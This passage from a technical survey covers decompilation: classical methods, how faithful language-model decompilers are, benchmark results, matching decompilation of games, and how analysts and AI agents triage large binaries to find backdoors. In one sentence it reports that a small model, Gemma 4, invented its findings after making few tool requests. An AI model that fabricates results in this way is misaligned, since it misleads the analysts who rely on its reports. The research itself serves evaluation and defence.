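Three structuring methods handle it differently. Phoenix prints both copies of `refresh()` and two gotos that the programmers never wrote. DREAM avoids gotos altogether, but has to repeat conditions to do so, and its output calls `unlock()` only if `fast && (!next || mode != EARLY)`. SAILR, the method that Basque and colleagues propose, looks for signs of particular GCC optimisations and reverses them. In this case it merges the two copies and recovers the original structure, including the one goto that belongs there. (The Linux kernel contains 3,754 gotos, so a decompiler that removes them all makes the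 code less like the source.)

Inlining causes a similar problem because nothing marks where the copied instructions begin and end. Some decompilers recognise the bodies of common library functions and put the calls back, but functions that occur in only one program are harder to identify.

Finally, the decompiler prints C-like text. It adds type conversions to make the code legal C. It uses the names it has found and makes up the rest, such as `a1` or `v3`. If an operation has no natural equivalent in C, Ghidra prints it like a function call. For example, `CONCAT31(x,y)` joins a three-byte `x` and a one-byte `y` into a four-byte number.

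### Language models as decompilers

A stripped binary contains no record that `a1` was once called `encoder`, so a tool that examines only the binary cannot recover the name. A language model trained on large amounts of source code may still guess it from how the function uses the variable.

According to Abusabha and Hwang, the first neural decompiler of this kind appeared in 2018 and translated short stretches of assembly code into C. In *SoK*, Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) reviewed eighteen methods that use large language models. The methods differ in the model's input and in how its output is used.

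Some models, such as one version of LLM4Decompile, are trained to translate assembly code for ordinary PC processors into C in one pass. Such a model has to do the work of every classical stage at once, including any arithmetic needed to recognise a division. SCCDEC adds a second attempt. It compiles the model's first draft, then gives the model the draft and the resulting assembly as an example. Even if the draft is wrong, the pair correctly shows how that source code compiles.

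Other models start from the output of a classical decompiler and improve it. In DeGPT, the model first identifies whether the code needs simpler structure, comments or better names. It then proposes edits and accepts or rejects each one after checking whether it changes the code's behaviour. Decompiler output looks much the same across processors, so this approach is easier to extend to unfamiliar ones. However, if the decompiler missed part of the function or got a type wrong, the model starts from that mistake.

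A third approach puts the model in a loop with a compiler and tests. DecLLM compiles the model's code, runs it and returns any error messages to the model for another attempt. Of the eighteen methods, five use a repair loop, twelve generate their answer without one, and one gives the model tools and lets it choose its own steps as an agent. In the tests by Kohli and colleagues, Agent4Decompile, which uses a loop, was the best at producing code that compiled and behaved like the original.

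Gaps are also easier to see in a classical decompiler's output than in a language model's. A reader who sees `a1` or `CONCAT31` knows that the tool has not identified something. A model might correctly name the third argument of `cbor_encoder_init` `size` or incorrectly name it `capacity`, and either name would look as though it came from the source. The model may also produce C that looks flawless but behaves slightly differently from the binary. Dramko and colleagues quote a reverse engineer from an earlier interview study who trusted Hex-Rays more because it is "only wrong in specific ways".

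Classical tools also make guesses without flagging them. For example, the false return value in `cbor_encoder_init` looks just like a real one. Tests can expose such errors, and a model's faulty arithmetic, if they run the affected code, but they can't expose a misleading variable name, because renaming a variable doesn't change what the program does.

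## How faithful automated decompilation is

Decompiled C can be easy to read and still behave differently from the original program. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that takes five signed integers and returns the position of the first one that is zero or negative. angr decompiled it into a tidy chain of `if` and `else if`, but declared all five numbers as unsigned. Read as an unsigned number, −1 is 4,294,967,295, so angr's version treats it as positive and moves on to the next number. Ghidra's version hides a side effect inside a condition and contains the line `return (0 < e) + 4`, which few programmers would write, but it gave the right answer on every input the researchers tried.

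### Ways to score a decompiler

Kohli and colleagues counted 53 different measures in 22 papers on decompiling with language models. Most are variants of these six:

| Measure | What the recovered code must do | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recompiles | Get through a compiler | Everything about its behaviour |
| Recompiles with its callers | Also accept the arguments that other code passes to it | The calculation |
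| Passes the supplied tests | Give the expected output on the few inputs that come with a benchmark | Behaviour on other inputs |
| Agrees on generated inputs | Do the same as the original on many inputs made up by a program | Behaviour on inputs that the program didn't make up |
| Matches byte for byte | Compile to the original machine code | Names, comments and stated purpose |
| Is readable | Score well with people, a language model or a formula | Everything about its behaviour |

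Researchers most often report whether decompiled code recompiles and whether it passes the supplied tests. There is some evidence that recompiling is a sign of quality. Yoda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation*, scored 19,625 decompilations of programs from OpenWrt, an open-source system for routers, and those that recompiled scored much higher overall. But part of the behaviour score is automatically zero for code that doesn't recompile, so the scoring method itself produces some of that difference.

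### Ten tests out of ten, and still wrong

Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, looked for code that passes every supplied test and then fails on other inputs. One of their cases is `decode6`, a function from the benchmark ExeBench. It converts a position number `v` into a column `x` and a row `y` on a grid, which it divides into vertical bands six columns wide. The last band takes whatever columns are left over. In outline, the original is:

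```
col = v / (height*6);
maxcol = (width-4) / 6;
D = 6;
if (col >= maxcol) { col = maxcol; D = width - maxcol*6; }
w = v - col*height*6;
*x = col*6 + w % D;
*y = height-1 - w / D;
```

For example, on a grid 16 columns wide and 8 rows high, each full band holds 48 positions, so position 100 is in the third band, which has only four columns. `D` becomes 4, `w` is 100 − 96 = 4, and the function returns column 12, row 6.

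SK2Decompile, a system that rewrites a classical decompiler's output, used a single variable for both `D` and the constant 6. When that variable changes to 4, the later lines calculate as if every band had four columns. `w` becomes 100 − 2 × 8 × 4 = 36, and the function returns column 8, row −2, which isn't on the grid.

LLM4Decompile made a subtler change. Its version tests whether `v >= maxcol*height*6`, where the original divides `v` and compares the result with `maxcol`. The two tests are equivalent on a grid of ordinary size. On a grid 10¹⁰ columns wide and 10⁹ rows high, however, the product is about 10¹⁹, which is too big for a 64-bit signed integer and wraps around to a negative number. The code then treats position 0 as part of the last band and computes its row as about −2 × 10¹⁸ instead of 999,999,999.

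ExeBench supplies ten tests for `decode6`. None uses a number above 124 or reaches the last band, so the SK2Decompile and LLM4Decompile versions both pass all ten. On 100 generated inputs, SK2Decompile's version matched the original 70 times and LLM4Decompile's 66 times. The unrefined output of Ghidra and Hex-Rays matched it all 100 times.

How serious each mistake is depends on how the decompiled code will be used. SK2Decompile's mistake would give wrong positions on small, ordinary grids. LLM4Decompile's mistake involves extremely large inputs, so someone who only wants to run the program may never encounter it, but it matters to an analyst looking for security flaws because attackers use such inputs.

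### More code that compiles, less that agrees

Liu, Raff and Micinski generated inputs with a fuzzer, a program that keeps altering inputs and saves the ones that reach new parts of the code. They ran the fuzzer on each original function, then ran both the original and the recompiled decompiler output on the saved inputs. They compared return values, global variables and other memory the function had written, and noted any crash or hang.

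The evaluation covered seven published systems and two configurations of the general-purpose model GLM-5.2, one that refined Hex-Rays output and one that translated assembly code directly. On established benchmarks, 12,133 outputs passed every supplied test, but 4.9% of those diverged from the original program on at least one generated input. The highest rate was 13%, for the system Nova on a set of small programming exercises. In 77% of the divergent cases, the only symptom was a different result, with no crash to alert the user. Conversely, 1.2% of the 15,379 outputs scored both ways matched the original on every generated input but failed a supplied test.

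These benchmarks are mostly short functions with simple arguments. The researchers also collected functions from real libraries on GitHub and functions with publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Neither set came with tests. The table's percentages are out of 291 GitHub functions and 287 vulnerable ones.

| System | Starts from | GitHub: compiles | GitHub: agrees | Vulnerable: compiles | Vulnerable: agrees | Vulnerable: crash gone |
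|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | Binary | 75 | 74 | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| Hex-Rays | Binary | 81 | 78 | 23 | 19 | 1 |
| LLM4Decompile | Ghidra | 90 | 62 | 64 | 38 | 9 |
| DeGPT | Ghidra | 74 | 69 | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | Hex-Rays | 80 | 71 | 31 | 25 | 3 |
| SK2Decompile | Hex-Rays | 41 | 32 | 11 | 7 | 2 |
| Idioms | Hex-Rays | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | Assembly | 41 | 28 | 23 | 8 | 4 |
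| Nova | Assembly | 11 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| AutoDecompiler | Assembly | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| SLaDe | Assembly | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

LLM4Decompile raised the share of GitHub functions that compile from Ghidra's 75% to 90%, but the share that behaved like the original fell from 74% to 62%. It fixed 42 functions that Ghidra had got wrong or that wouldn't compile, and broke 77 that Ghidra had got right. Nearly all of Ghidra's output that compiles behaves correctly, so a user can usually take a successful build as a sign that the code is right. With LLM4Decompile, about three in ten of the functions that compile behave differently from the original, and the user can't tell which. The true figures may be worse, because the generated inputs reached on average only 82% of the branches in the GitHub functions.

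Most of the errors seem to come from models inventing missing details. Where Hex-Rays prints `*(_DWORD *)(a1 + 40)`, a model producing natural C has to make up a record type and a field name. On the GitHub functions, 53% of the compiled outputs that contained a newly introduced field, type or called function diverged, against 20% of those that didn't. The gap remained when Liu, Raff and Micinski compared functions of similar length. Harder functions may lead to both more invention and more errors, so this doesn't prove that one causes the other. But DeGPT, which edits Ghidra's output in place, stayed close to Ghidra's agreement rate. It removed only 16% of Ghidra's placeholders, while LLM4Decompile removed nearly all of them.

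### Vulnerabilities that vanish

The last column of the table matters most for security work. Each vulnerable function came with an input that crashes the original. LLM4Decompile produced code that compiled for 183 functions, and in 25 of them, or 8.7% of the whole set, that input no longer caused a crash. The same happened in 11 of the 66 functions that GLM-5.2 recovered from assembly. Ghidra's own output never lost a crash.

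A vulnerability often depends on a detail such as the width of an integer, a constant, or a missing check, and a model can change any of these while tidying up. In effect it repairs the bug, but only in the analyst's copy. An analyst who fuzzes the recovered code would then conclude that the function is safe, while the binary on customers' machines is still vulnerable. (In some other cases the crash survived but an output or a global variable changed, so a check that looked only for crashes would have missed the difference.)

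### Optimisation, missing names and other processors

Kohli and colleagues tested a wider range of conditions. They compiled 500 functions from ExeBench for nine processor architectures at five optimisation settings, with and without symbol names, which makes 45,000 samples for each system. The table gives percentages of samples, except in the last column, which uses a readability formula to compare the output with Ghidra's. A positive number there means the output is easier to read than Ghidra's.

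| System | Starts from | Passes tests | Passes, unoptimised | Passes, most optimised | Same bytes | Readability gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | Ghidra | 58 | 64 | 54 | 22 | 0.05 |
| FidelityGPT | Ghidra | 35 | 42 | 32 | 17 | 0.42 |
| SK2Decompile | Ghidra | 33 | 42 | 30 | 19 | 0.33 |
| LLM4Decompile | Ghidra | 26 | 32 | 25 | 14 | 0.10 |
| DeGPT | Ghidra | 25 | 30 | 22 | 10 | 0.31 |
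| SCCDEC | Assembly | 7 | 9 | 7 | 6 | −0.33 |
| LLM4Decompile | Assembly | 5 | 7 | 4 | 4 | −0.47 |
| Nova | Assembly | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | −0.29 |

Agent4Decompile, with its repair loop, passes the tests far more often than the others, but its code is hardly more readable than Ghidra's. In a separate experiment, Kohli and colleagues gave an ordinary language model one round of compiler errors. The share of functions that passed rose from 47% to 59%, but readability fell because the model added defensive code to make the functions compile.

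The effect of compiler optimisation depends on the tool and the measure. In the results of Kohli and colleagues, optimisation lowers the pass rate of every system, though not dramatically, but makes byte-for-byte matches more common. Agent4Decompile matched 10% of unoptimised functions and 28% at the lowest level of optimisation, probably because an optimising compiler reduces many differently written versions of a function to the same instructions. Liu, Huang and colleagues used language models to repair the output of classical decompilers for whole programs. In their results, the most heavily optimised binaries gave the least readable code, but that code behaved correctly most often.

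Stripping the names made almost no difference to behaviour in the better systems. Agent4Decompile's pass rate was 59% with names and 58% without. The pass rate for LLM4Decompile working from Ghidra output fell from 29% to 23%, and its readability gain nearly disappeared.

The processor mattered more. Agent4Decompile passed the tests for 61% to 68% of functions on most architectures, but only about 40% on the two ARM designs for small embedded devices. Models that read assembly directly hardly transfer to other processors. LLM4Decompile's assembly version passed 22% on the 64-bit PC processors it was trained for and practically none on 32-bit ones. Systems that start from Ghidra's more uniform output avoid most of this problem.

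### Languages other than C

To test other source languages, Kohli and colleagues had a model translate 50 of the C functions into C++, Go, Rust, Fortran and Ada, checked the translations against the tests, and compiled them. They then asked a general-purpose model to recover source code from the binaries, with one round of feedback from compiler errors. It got 59% of the C functions right. When it had to write in the original language, it got 16% right for Go, 12% for C++, 11% for Fortran, and 1% each for Rust and Ada. When it wrote C instead, its accuracy rose to 29% for Fortran, 27% for C++, 13% for Ada and 10% for Rust, but fell for Go.

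Each figure rests on 100 binaries, so 1% is a single success. Most of the recovered C++ and Rust compiled, but the test program couldn't call it because the function's arguments had the wrong form. The recovered Fortran usually ran but gave wrong answers. Classical decompilers are designed around C, and Rust and Go binaries also contain a lot of code, such as checks on array bounds, that the programmer never wrote and has no natural equivalent in C.

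### When the test is at fault

Some of these failures are weak evidence against the decompiler. On a 64-bit PC running Linux, a function receives integers in one set of registers and floating-point numbers in another. A function that takes an `int` and then a `float` therefore compiles to the same instructions as one that takes them in the opposite order. A decompiler given only the function has to guess the order, and it fails the test if it guesses wrong.

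Ashok, Divakaran and Balachandran (2026) found in *ExeBench-FHD* that 11.5% of the functions in ExeBench's main test set mix types in this way. Others have an argument they never use, which the compiler may drop, or read a constant that the compiler stores outside the function. A real binary would usually provide the information needed to resolve all three problems, since it contains the constants and the code that calls the function. When Ashok and colleagues gave the model GPT-6 Sol this context, its pass rate on the affected functions rose by about 10 to 26 percentage points, depending on the problem and the processor. Kohli and colleagues took their functions from the same test set, so their figures may understate what the systems could do with a complete binary.

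Recovering a whole program is also harder because errors accumulate across functions. If each of thirty functions independently had a 90% chance of being right, all thirty would be right only about 4% of the time. Liu, Huang and colleagues grouped 240 small functions into eight programs, compiled these into 640 binaries, and let a language model repair each decompiled program for up to 50 rounds. With the best pairing of decompiler and model, 22.3% of the programs reproduced at least part of the original's output and 1.2% reproduced all of it.

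### Matching decompilation of video games

Hobbyists who decompile old video games use a much stricter standard, a byte-for-byte match with the original binary. *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* (gambiconf) reports that *Super Mario 64* and *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* both have complete matching decompilations.

A volunteer takes one function at a time, reads its assembly code, writes C that seems to do the same thing, compiles it, and compares the resulting assembly with the original. If two registers are swapped or an instruction is in the wrong place, the volunteer rewrites the C and tries again. Declaring variables in a different order may be enough to fix the mismatch. This process usually requires the original compiler and settings, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of decomp.me, a website where volunteers work on such functions together. Another compiler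 could produce different bytes even from the programmer's own source.

This is slow work for people, but it suits AI agents very well. The check is fast and automatic and needs no test inputs, so an agent can attempt a function hundreds of times without supervision. A failed attempt produces a list of the exact instructions that differ, which is much more useful than a message that a test failed. Because each function is a separate problem with a definite end, many agents can work on a game at once.

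The hobbyist site decomp.dev opened in 2024 to track these projects and displayed progress bars to motivate contributors, according to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*. At first people did most of the matching. The developer of one project, which decompiles the Nintendo 64 game *Snowboard Kids 2*, had already had some useful results from coding agents. Willison, who blogs about AI and software, reports that progress sped up enormously when the developer switched to Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, running in the agent Claude Code. gambiconf used Claude Code on a 2001 Game Boy Advance game with unusually long functions, and with two other contributors decompiled 51% of the game's code. The agent also found a hidden joke feature that had gone unnoticed for 25 years.

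### The closing of decomp.dev

On 15 October 2026, decomp.dev announced that it was closing. Its administrator, known as Encounter, wrote that matching a game of moderate size had historically taken several people years. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, quotes Encounter as saying that recent models are much better at following complex directions, looking up names in other sources and, with enough guidance, writing natural code.

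Encounter didn't blame AI itself, and thought it could speed up decompilation considerably if people guided it and reviewed the results. But Encounter complained that "the community aspect of decompilation has been broken". People were copying unfinished projects, having AI complete them, and publishing the result without contributing to the original. The progress bars had become a "hollow numbers game" for people who wanted to see a percentage rise. McClure (2026) reported in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* that other decompilation communities had given up as well by November.

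### What an exact check catches

Encounter also objected to people who call any PC version of a game a decompilation. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) quotes the administrator as saying that the main purpose was always research into how the games work. Anyone with an AI subscription can now make a basic PC version that runs, without understanding any of it, but that version is no help in adding features.

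A byte-for-byte match doesn't guarantee understanding. Some compilers turn `x < 0 ? 0 : x`, which replaces negative numbers with zero, into a shift and a mask. Someone who writes the shift and mask in C may get a perfect match without noticing what the line is for. Hobbyists call this a fake match. According to the description Willison quotes, the *Snowboard Kids 2* project requires both matching bytes and simple C that a programmer of the time might plausibly have written, but no automatic check can confirm that the second requirement is met.

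The check does rule out errors in behaviour. SK2Decompile's version of `decode6` multiplies by a variable where the original multiplies by six, so it would compile to different instructions and fail the check, even if nobody thought to test a grid whose last band is narrow. Code in which a model had silently repaired a vulnerability would also fail. Language models can finish decompiling whole games, while the systems in the benchmarks get many single functions wrong, largely because the check in a matching project catches the models' mistakes.

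Besides having an exact check, the game projects use some of the strongest available models, with many attempts and some human guidance, whereas most of the benchmarked systems are smaller and several get only one attempt. Stronger models would presumably make fewer of these mistakes, but without an exact check, a user still couldn't tell which functions contained the remaining ones.

Outside games, analysts often don't know which compiler and settings produced a binary, and obfuscated code may not correspond to any natural source. They can still run the binary and the recovered code on the same generated inputs and compare the results, which would have exposed both errors in `decode6`. But in the GitHub functions, such inputs missed nearly a fifth of the branches, so the comparison would miss any errors there.

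## How analysts find the parts of a huge binary that matter

Program files range from a few megabytes to hundreds, and analysts rarely try to decompile a whole one. *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* records Nanda's notes of advice from Yona, a reverse engineer who considers working through a whole program a massive waste of time. Yona starts with educated guesses about the program and translates as few instructions as he can to find out which guess is right.

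*An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which people took 39 minutes on average to answer common malware questions about fewer than 150 lines of decompiled code. At that rate, a million lines would take more than two working years. Most of that time would be wasted, because most questions concern a small part of the program. Someone who wants to know whether a photo editor uploads its users' pictures can ignore the brushes and filters. In the part that matters, though, the analyst may need details as exact as whether a function stores a number in 16 bits or 32.

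Triage means deciding which small part deserves this close reading.

### Following clues into the code

Votipka and colleagues asked 16 experienced reverse engineers to retrace a recent analysis while sharing their screens. Some looked for malware and others for vulnerabilities, but they worked in much the same way. They began with an overview of the program, scanned the functions that looked promising, and then ran small experiments to answer specific questions. With those answers, they usually went back to scanning.

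Seven of the 16 analysts started by running the program and watching what it did. One saw a pop-up about the free version's limited features. The program had no box for entering a licence code, so he guessed it checked the licence over the internet. He then searched the binary for the pop-up's text, because he expected the licence check to be near the code that displayed the pop-up.

Fifteen of the 16 listed the program's strings (pieces of text stored in the binary) and the functions it imports from the operating system or shared libraries. Even a stripped binary usually contains both. The imports are useful because a program generally needs the operating system's help to open a file, contact another computer or start another program.

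AI agents can follow such clues too. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) added a backdoor to the web server lighttpd. The backdoor ran any command an attacker put in an undocumented part of a web request. Claude Opus 4.5 first searched the strings of the server and its 26 libraries for words such as "shell" and "backdoor", and found nothing suspicious. It then listed the imported functions and noticed that one library used `popen`, which runs shell commands.

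The model then looked up the cross-references to `popen`, which are the places in the code that refer to it. These led to a function called `li_check_debug_header`. The model decompiled that function, found that it ran text from the request as a command, and confirmed that the server called it. The search took less than five minutes. It was easier than many because the library still contained the function's revealing name.

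Analysts also need to recognise code they can ignore, since a binary may contain thousands of functions from the compiler or standard libraries. Two of Votipka's participants used Lumina, a service that labels well-known functions automatically. Others relied on rules of thumb. One skipped any function that the rest of the program referred to 100 times, since it was probably something like an error check added by the compiler. Another started with the largest functions when she had no better clue and could tell the program's own code from library code.

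Analysts who can't find the relevant code by reading may find it with a debugger. Yona gives the example of looking for the code in Photoshop that checks the serial number. A wrong number produces a pop-up, which the program creates by calling a Windows function named `MessageBoxA`. The analyst sets a breakpoint, an instruction to the debugger to halt the program, at each call to this function and then enters a wrong number. The program halts at the call that creates the pop-up. The debugger can also show the call stack, which lists the functions that are waiting for another function to finish. One of them very probably contains the code that determines whether to show the pop-up.

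### Distinctive patterns

Experienced analysts recognise many pieces of code without reading them in full. One of Votipka's participants was reading a short function line by line when he noticed that it filled a list with the numbers 0 to 51. He concluded that the list represented a deck of cards and stopped reading. Others paste unusual constants into a search engine, because some algorithms, such as the checksum MD5, always start from the same numbers.

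Yona's main example is image decompression. A program that opens compressed pictures must decompress them, which involves a lot of floating-point multiplication. Such multiplication is rare in most other code and easy to spot because processors have separate instructions for it. If the code that reads images calls a large block of floating-point multiplications, that block is very likely the decompressor, though the call alone would be only weak evidence.

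To see how the two clues combine, suppose the image-reading code calls 1,000 functions, 20 of which do decompression. Sixteen of the 20 are full of floating-point multiplication, but only two of the other 980 are. A function picked at random from the 1,000 has a 2% chance of being part of the decompressor. For a function full of floating-point multiplication, the chance is 16 in 18, or 89%.

The other four decompression functions don't have this pattern. Some image decoders use whole-number arithmetic, so an analyst who finds no floating-point multiplication can't conclude that the program has no decompressor.

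A pattern gives the analyst a hypothesis, which still needs testing. One participant thought a piece of malware used Blowfish, a published encryption method. He downloaded an open-source version and compared its structure with the malware's code. He then ran both on a file of zeros to see whether the malware's author had modified the method. Thirteen of the 16 participants tested hypotheses by running the program. Nine sometimes read code line by line, usually because it was short or the program was hard to run. Votipka and colleagues never saw anyone read more than 50 lines this way.

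### How experts save time

In *RE-Mind*, Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2022) measured which code people read and which they skipped. Their 72 participants analysed the assembly code of two small programs on a website that blurred every basic block except the one under the mouse pointer. Of the 155 blocks in the two programs, 94 mattered for the solution.

The median expert never looked at 24 of the blocks, while the median novice missed only 6. Experts also dismissed about 22% of the blocks they visited after one glance of under two seconds, compared with 7% for novices. They finished in 92 minutes on average, against 340 for novices. That difference in time is partly due to how the groups were defined, since Mantovani and colleagues classed anyone who took longer than 172 minutes as a novice. But the recordings show that experts also read less than novices, and that the five fastest read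 less than the five slowest.

Language models can supply some of this experience. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) had 24 novices and 24 experts each analyse two programs, with a language model's help on one chosen at random. The model could summarise functions, suggest names and identify well-known algorithms. With its help, novices' comprehension rate (their score for understanding divided by the time they took) rose by about 98% and matched that of the experts. Participants also worked through functions that implemented well-known algorithms up to 2.4 times faster.

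Experts gained little overall, and false information from the model sometimes harmed their work, particularly when they were looking for vulnerabilities. Participants recovered at least 66% more names, comments and types with the model, but most of its suggestions were unhelpful. These results come from models available in 2024 and 2025, which served as assistants and were not used to choose what to investigate.

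### Agents that read nearly everything once

In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave the same two programs to AI agents working alone: RPC, a server with its own network protocol, and Secrets, an encrypted file manager. Nine models attempted each program five times, using the disassembler and decompiler IDA Pro but no debugger. A grading model checked each report for seven points that showed an understanding of the program.

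Three of the models, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, matched the ten best human participants on both programs, meaning the data ruled out their being more than one point worse. Each of the other six missed this standard on at least one program. The table compares the three successful models with the ten best people on each program. The last three rows are medians.

| | RPC: people | RPC: agents | Secrets: people | Secrets: agents |
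|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 7 | 6.7 | 6.6 to 6.8 | 5.5 | 6.0 to 6.2 |
| Average time in minutes | 75 | 10.5 | 47 | 11 |
| Share of functions viewed | 93% | 96% | 94% | 88% |
| Moves that were jumps | 7% | 82% | 31% | 74% |
| Views of functions already seen | 86% | 8% | 77% | 6% |

A jump is a move between two functions at different depths in the program, neither of which calls the other. People mostly followed calls from function to function, kept returning to code they had already seen, and renamed functions and left notes as they learned more. The agents fetched functions from all over the program, rarely looked at one twice and, in the best runs, never renamed anything. They could probably do without notes because the code they had fetched was still in their context window, the text a model can take into account at once.

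Doria and colleagues call this greedy fetching, and it seems to be a response to poor information. When they gave the same three models the original source code instead of decompiled code, the share of functions viewed fell by about a quarter on RPC and by more than half on Secrets, with no loss of understanding.

For weaker models, finding the right code was a large part of the difficulty. Gemma 4, a model that fits on a single graphics processor, averaged 3.2 points on RPC when it had to look up functions itself and 6.8 when it received the whole decompiled program. In 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero, the model made at most two useful requests to the disassembler and then invented its findings.

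The two programs were public before some of the models were trained, so those models may have seen the source code. Both programs were also small enough for an agent to fetch nearly all the code. To find out how often that would be possible in practice, Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 real binaries, 1,000 each from Windows system files, popular Windows applications, Linux system files and popular Linux applications. The output exceeded a context window of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) for 1.9% of the Linux system files and 39.1% of the Windows applications. Disassembly takes up about twice as much space as decompiled code, so it would exceed the limit more often.

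Radey, West and Fawaz (2026) point out in *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* that a model given a large program in pieces may miss connections that run through the whole program, or encounter functions and variables defined in a piece outside its context window. Even a program that fits in the window may be too complicated for the model to understand. The comparison of lengths did not test this.

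### Results on larger programs

AI companies have since released stronger models than those Doria and colleagues tested, and some results exist for larger programs. Vals AI's *ReverseEngBench* (2026) uses 19 programs averaging about 17,000 lines of source code. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that developers wrote the programs from scratch so that no model could recognise them from its training data. The developers compiled the programs into 262 versions, many with protections against analysis, and set six tasks for each.

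| Kind of program | GPT-5.6 Sol: tasks completed, of 6 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network protocols | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Recovering file formats | 4.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Games | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Malware | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

GPT-5.5's scores are low, given that a closely related model matched the best people on RPC and Secrets. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol does much better, but it completed all six tasks for only 8% of the malware versions and none of the games. Size isn't the only reason for the low scores, since Vals AI's most expensive failures were mostly on protected versions. Seventeen thousand lines is also small compared with a web browser or an operating system.

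Grabowski and colleagues used larger files, of up to about 40 megabytes. They put backdoors in several network programs and asked agents for the address of the function responsible. In February 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 49% of the tasks. Across the models, 28% of the tests on clean binaries produced a false alarm. The backdoors were not well hidden, and the researchers thought a skilled person could find them fairly easily.

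In one failure, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the backdoored function but didn't recognize the backdoor. The program was dnsmasq, which assigns network addresses to computers, and the backdoor ran any command that arrived in a certain field of a network message. The model found the string `/bin/sh`, the name of the program that runs shell commands, followed it to the function and saw the command being executed. But dnsmasq also has a legitimate feature that runs scripts, and the model assumed it had found that feature and moved on to other functions without checking where the command came from.

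*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles and found a similar weakness. On hard puzzles, the models usually recovered the program's structure but got stuck on understanding what the code did. More time or a larger budget rarely helped. The result shows that finding the right code isn't enough, but the puzzles are much smaller than the programs analysts work on, so finding it may still be hard in a large binary.

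*TRIAGE-CPG* (2026) found that different language models followed different triage policies when given the same evidence and budget. Its system sorts suspicious Windows programs, each of which can decompile into thousands of functions. An ordinary program first ranks the functions without a language model, and the model can then examine only a limited number of them.

### Why finding is not ruling out

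All these methods help an analyst find relevant code. They are much less useful for showing that a program contains nothing harmful, because harmful code may be in the parts the analyst has not read.

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which contains a branch that sends the user's files to an attacker. The branch runs only if an incoming message starts with one particular four-byte value. An analyst closely reads 200 functions, or 2%. If the analyst's choice of functions is unrelated to where the branch is, the chance of missing it is 98%.

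Running the program hardly helps. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible four-byte values, so a million messages with random first four bytes have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of triggering the branch. An analyst who does both still has a 98% chance of missing the branch.

Good triage improves these odds if the branch leaves clues that analysts look for. If the clues made the function containing the branch 25 times as likely to be among the 200, the chance of missing it would fall to 50%. But an attacker can try to remove the clues, and one who knows that analysts skip functions with 100 cross-references can put the branch in one of those.

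Skilled analysts leave some code unread even in very small programs. If someone had added harmful code to a randomly chosen block of the 155 in the experiment by Mantovani and colleagues, the median expert would have had a 15% chance of never opening that block, compared with 4% for the median novice. The expert's chance of missing the code would be about a third if a two-second glance was also too short to notice it. Experts are efficient because they skip code, but this makes them worse at ruling out harmful code.

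A clean report from an AI agent is limited evidence too. The leaderboard in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* covers 26 models, which newer ones have since overtaken. One version of GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% of the backdoors and raised no false alarms. At those rates, if it checked 10,000 programs, 100 of which had backdoors like those in the test, it would find 46 and pass the other 9,954, including 54 with backdoors. The chance that a program contained a backdoor would therefore fall from 1% before the check to about 0.5% after it passed. The reduction would be smaller for better-hidden backdoors. Even when the agent finds a backdoor, the attacker may have planted a second.

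Sometimes an analyst can rule out a behaviour without reading the whole program. Programs usually send data over the internet through the operating system, so the analyst can examine every place where the program asks the operating system to open a connection. This covers the unread functions too, but only if the list of places is complete. One of Votipka's participants was suspicious of a piece of malware because it called `GetProcAddress`, a Windows function that looks up other functions while the program runs. Functions found this way need not appear in the program's list of imported functions. Radey and colleagues add that some programs load more code only after they start, and may download it, in which case the harmful part isn't in the file.

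## What no general method can decide, or decide quickly

No method can always determine what a program can do, even if an analyst has time to read every function in the binary. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost every question about what programs compute.

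### Rice's theorem

Suppose `halts(p, x)` always answers correctly whether program `p` stops when it runs on input `x`. A programmer could then write this:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p): loop forever
    else: stop
```

When `contrary` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` reports that it stops, and it stops if `halts` reports that it loops. Either answer is wrong, so `halts` cannot exist.

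Rice's theorem is about the function a program computes, meaning the output, if any, that it gives for each input. If a property depends only on this function, and some programs have the property while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether that program has it.

For example, suppose someone had a perfect checker for whether a program outputs the word LEAK on at least one input. Let `leaky` be a program that does. To find out whether `p` stops on `x`, they could write:

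```
test(y):
    run p on x and ignore the result
    return leaky(y)
```

If `p` stops on `x`, `test` computes the same function as `leaky`. If `p` never stops on `x`, `test` never stops either and outputs nothing. The checker's answer about `test` would reveal whether `p` stops on `x`, which no program can decide in general. The same construction works for any property that an endless loop lacks. If an endless loop has the property, a program without it replaces `leaky`.

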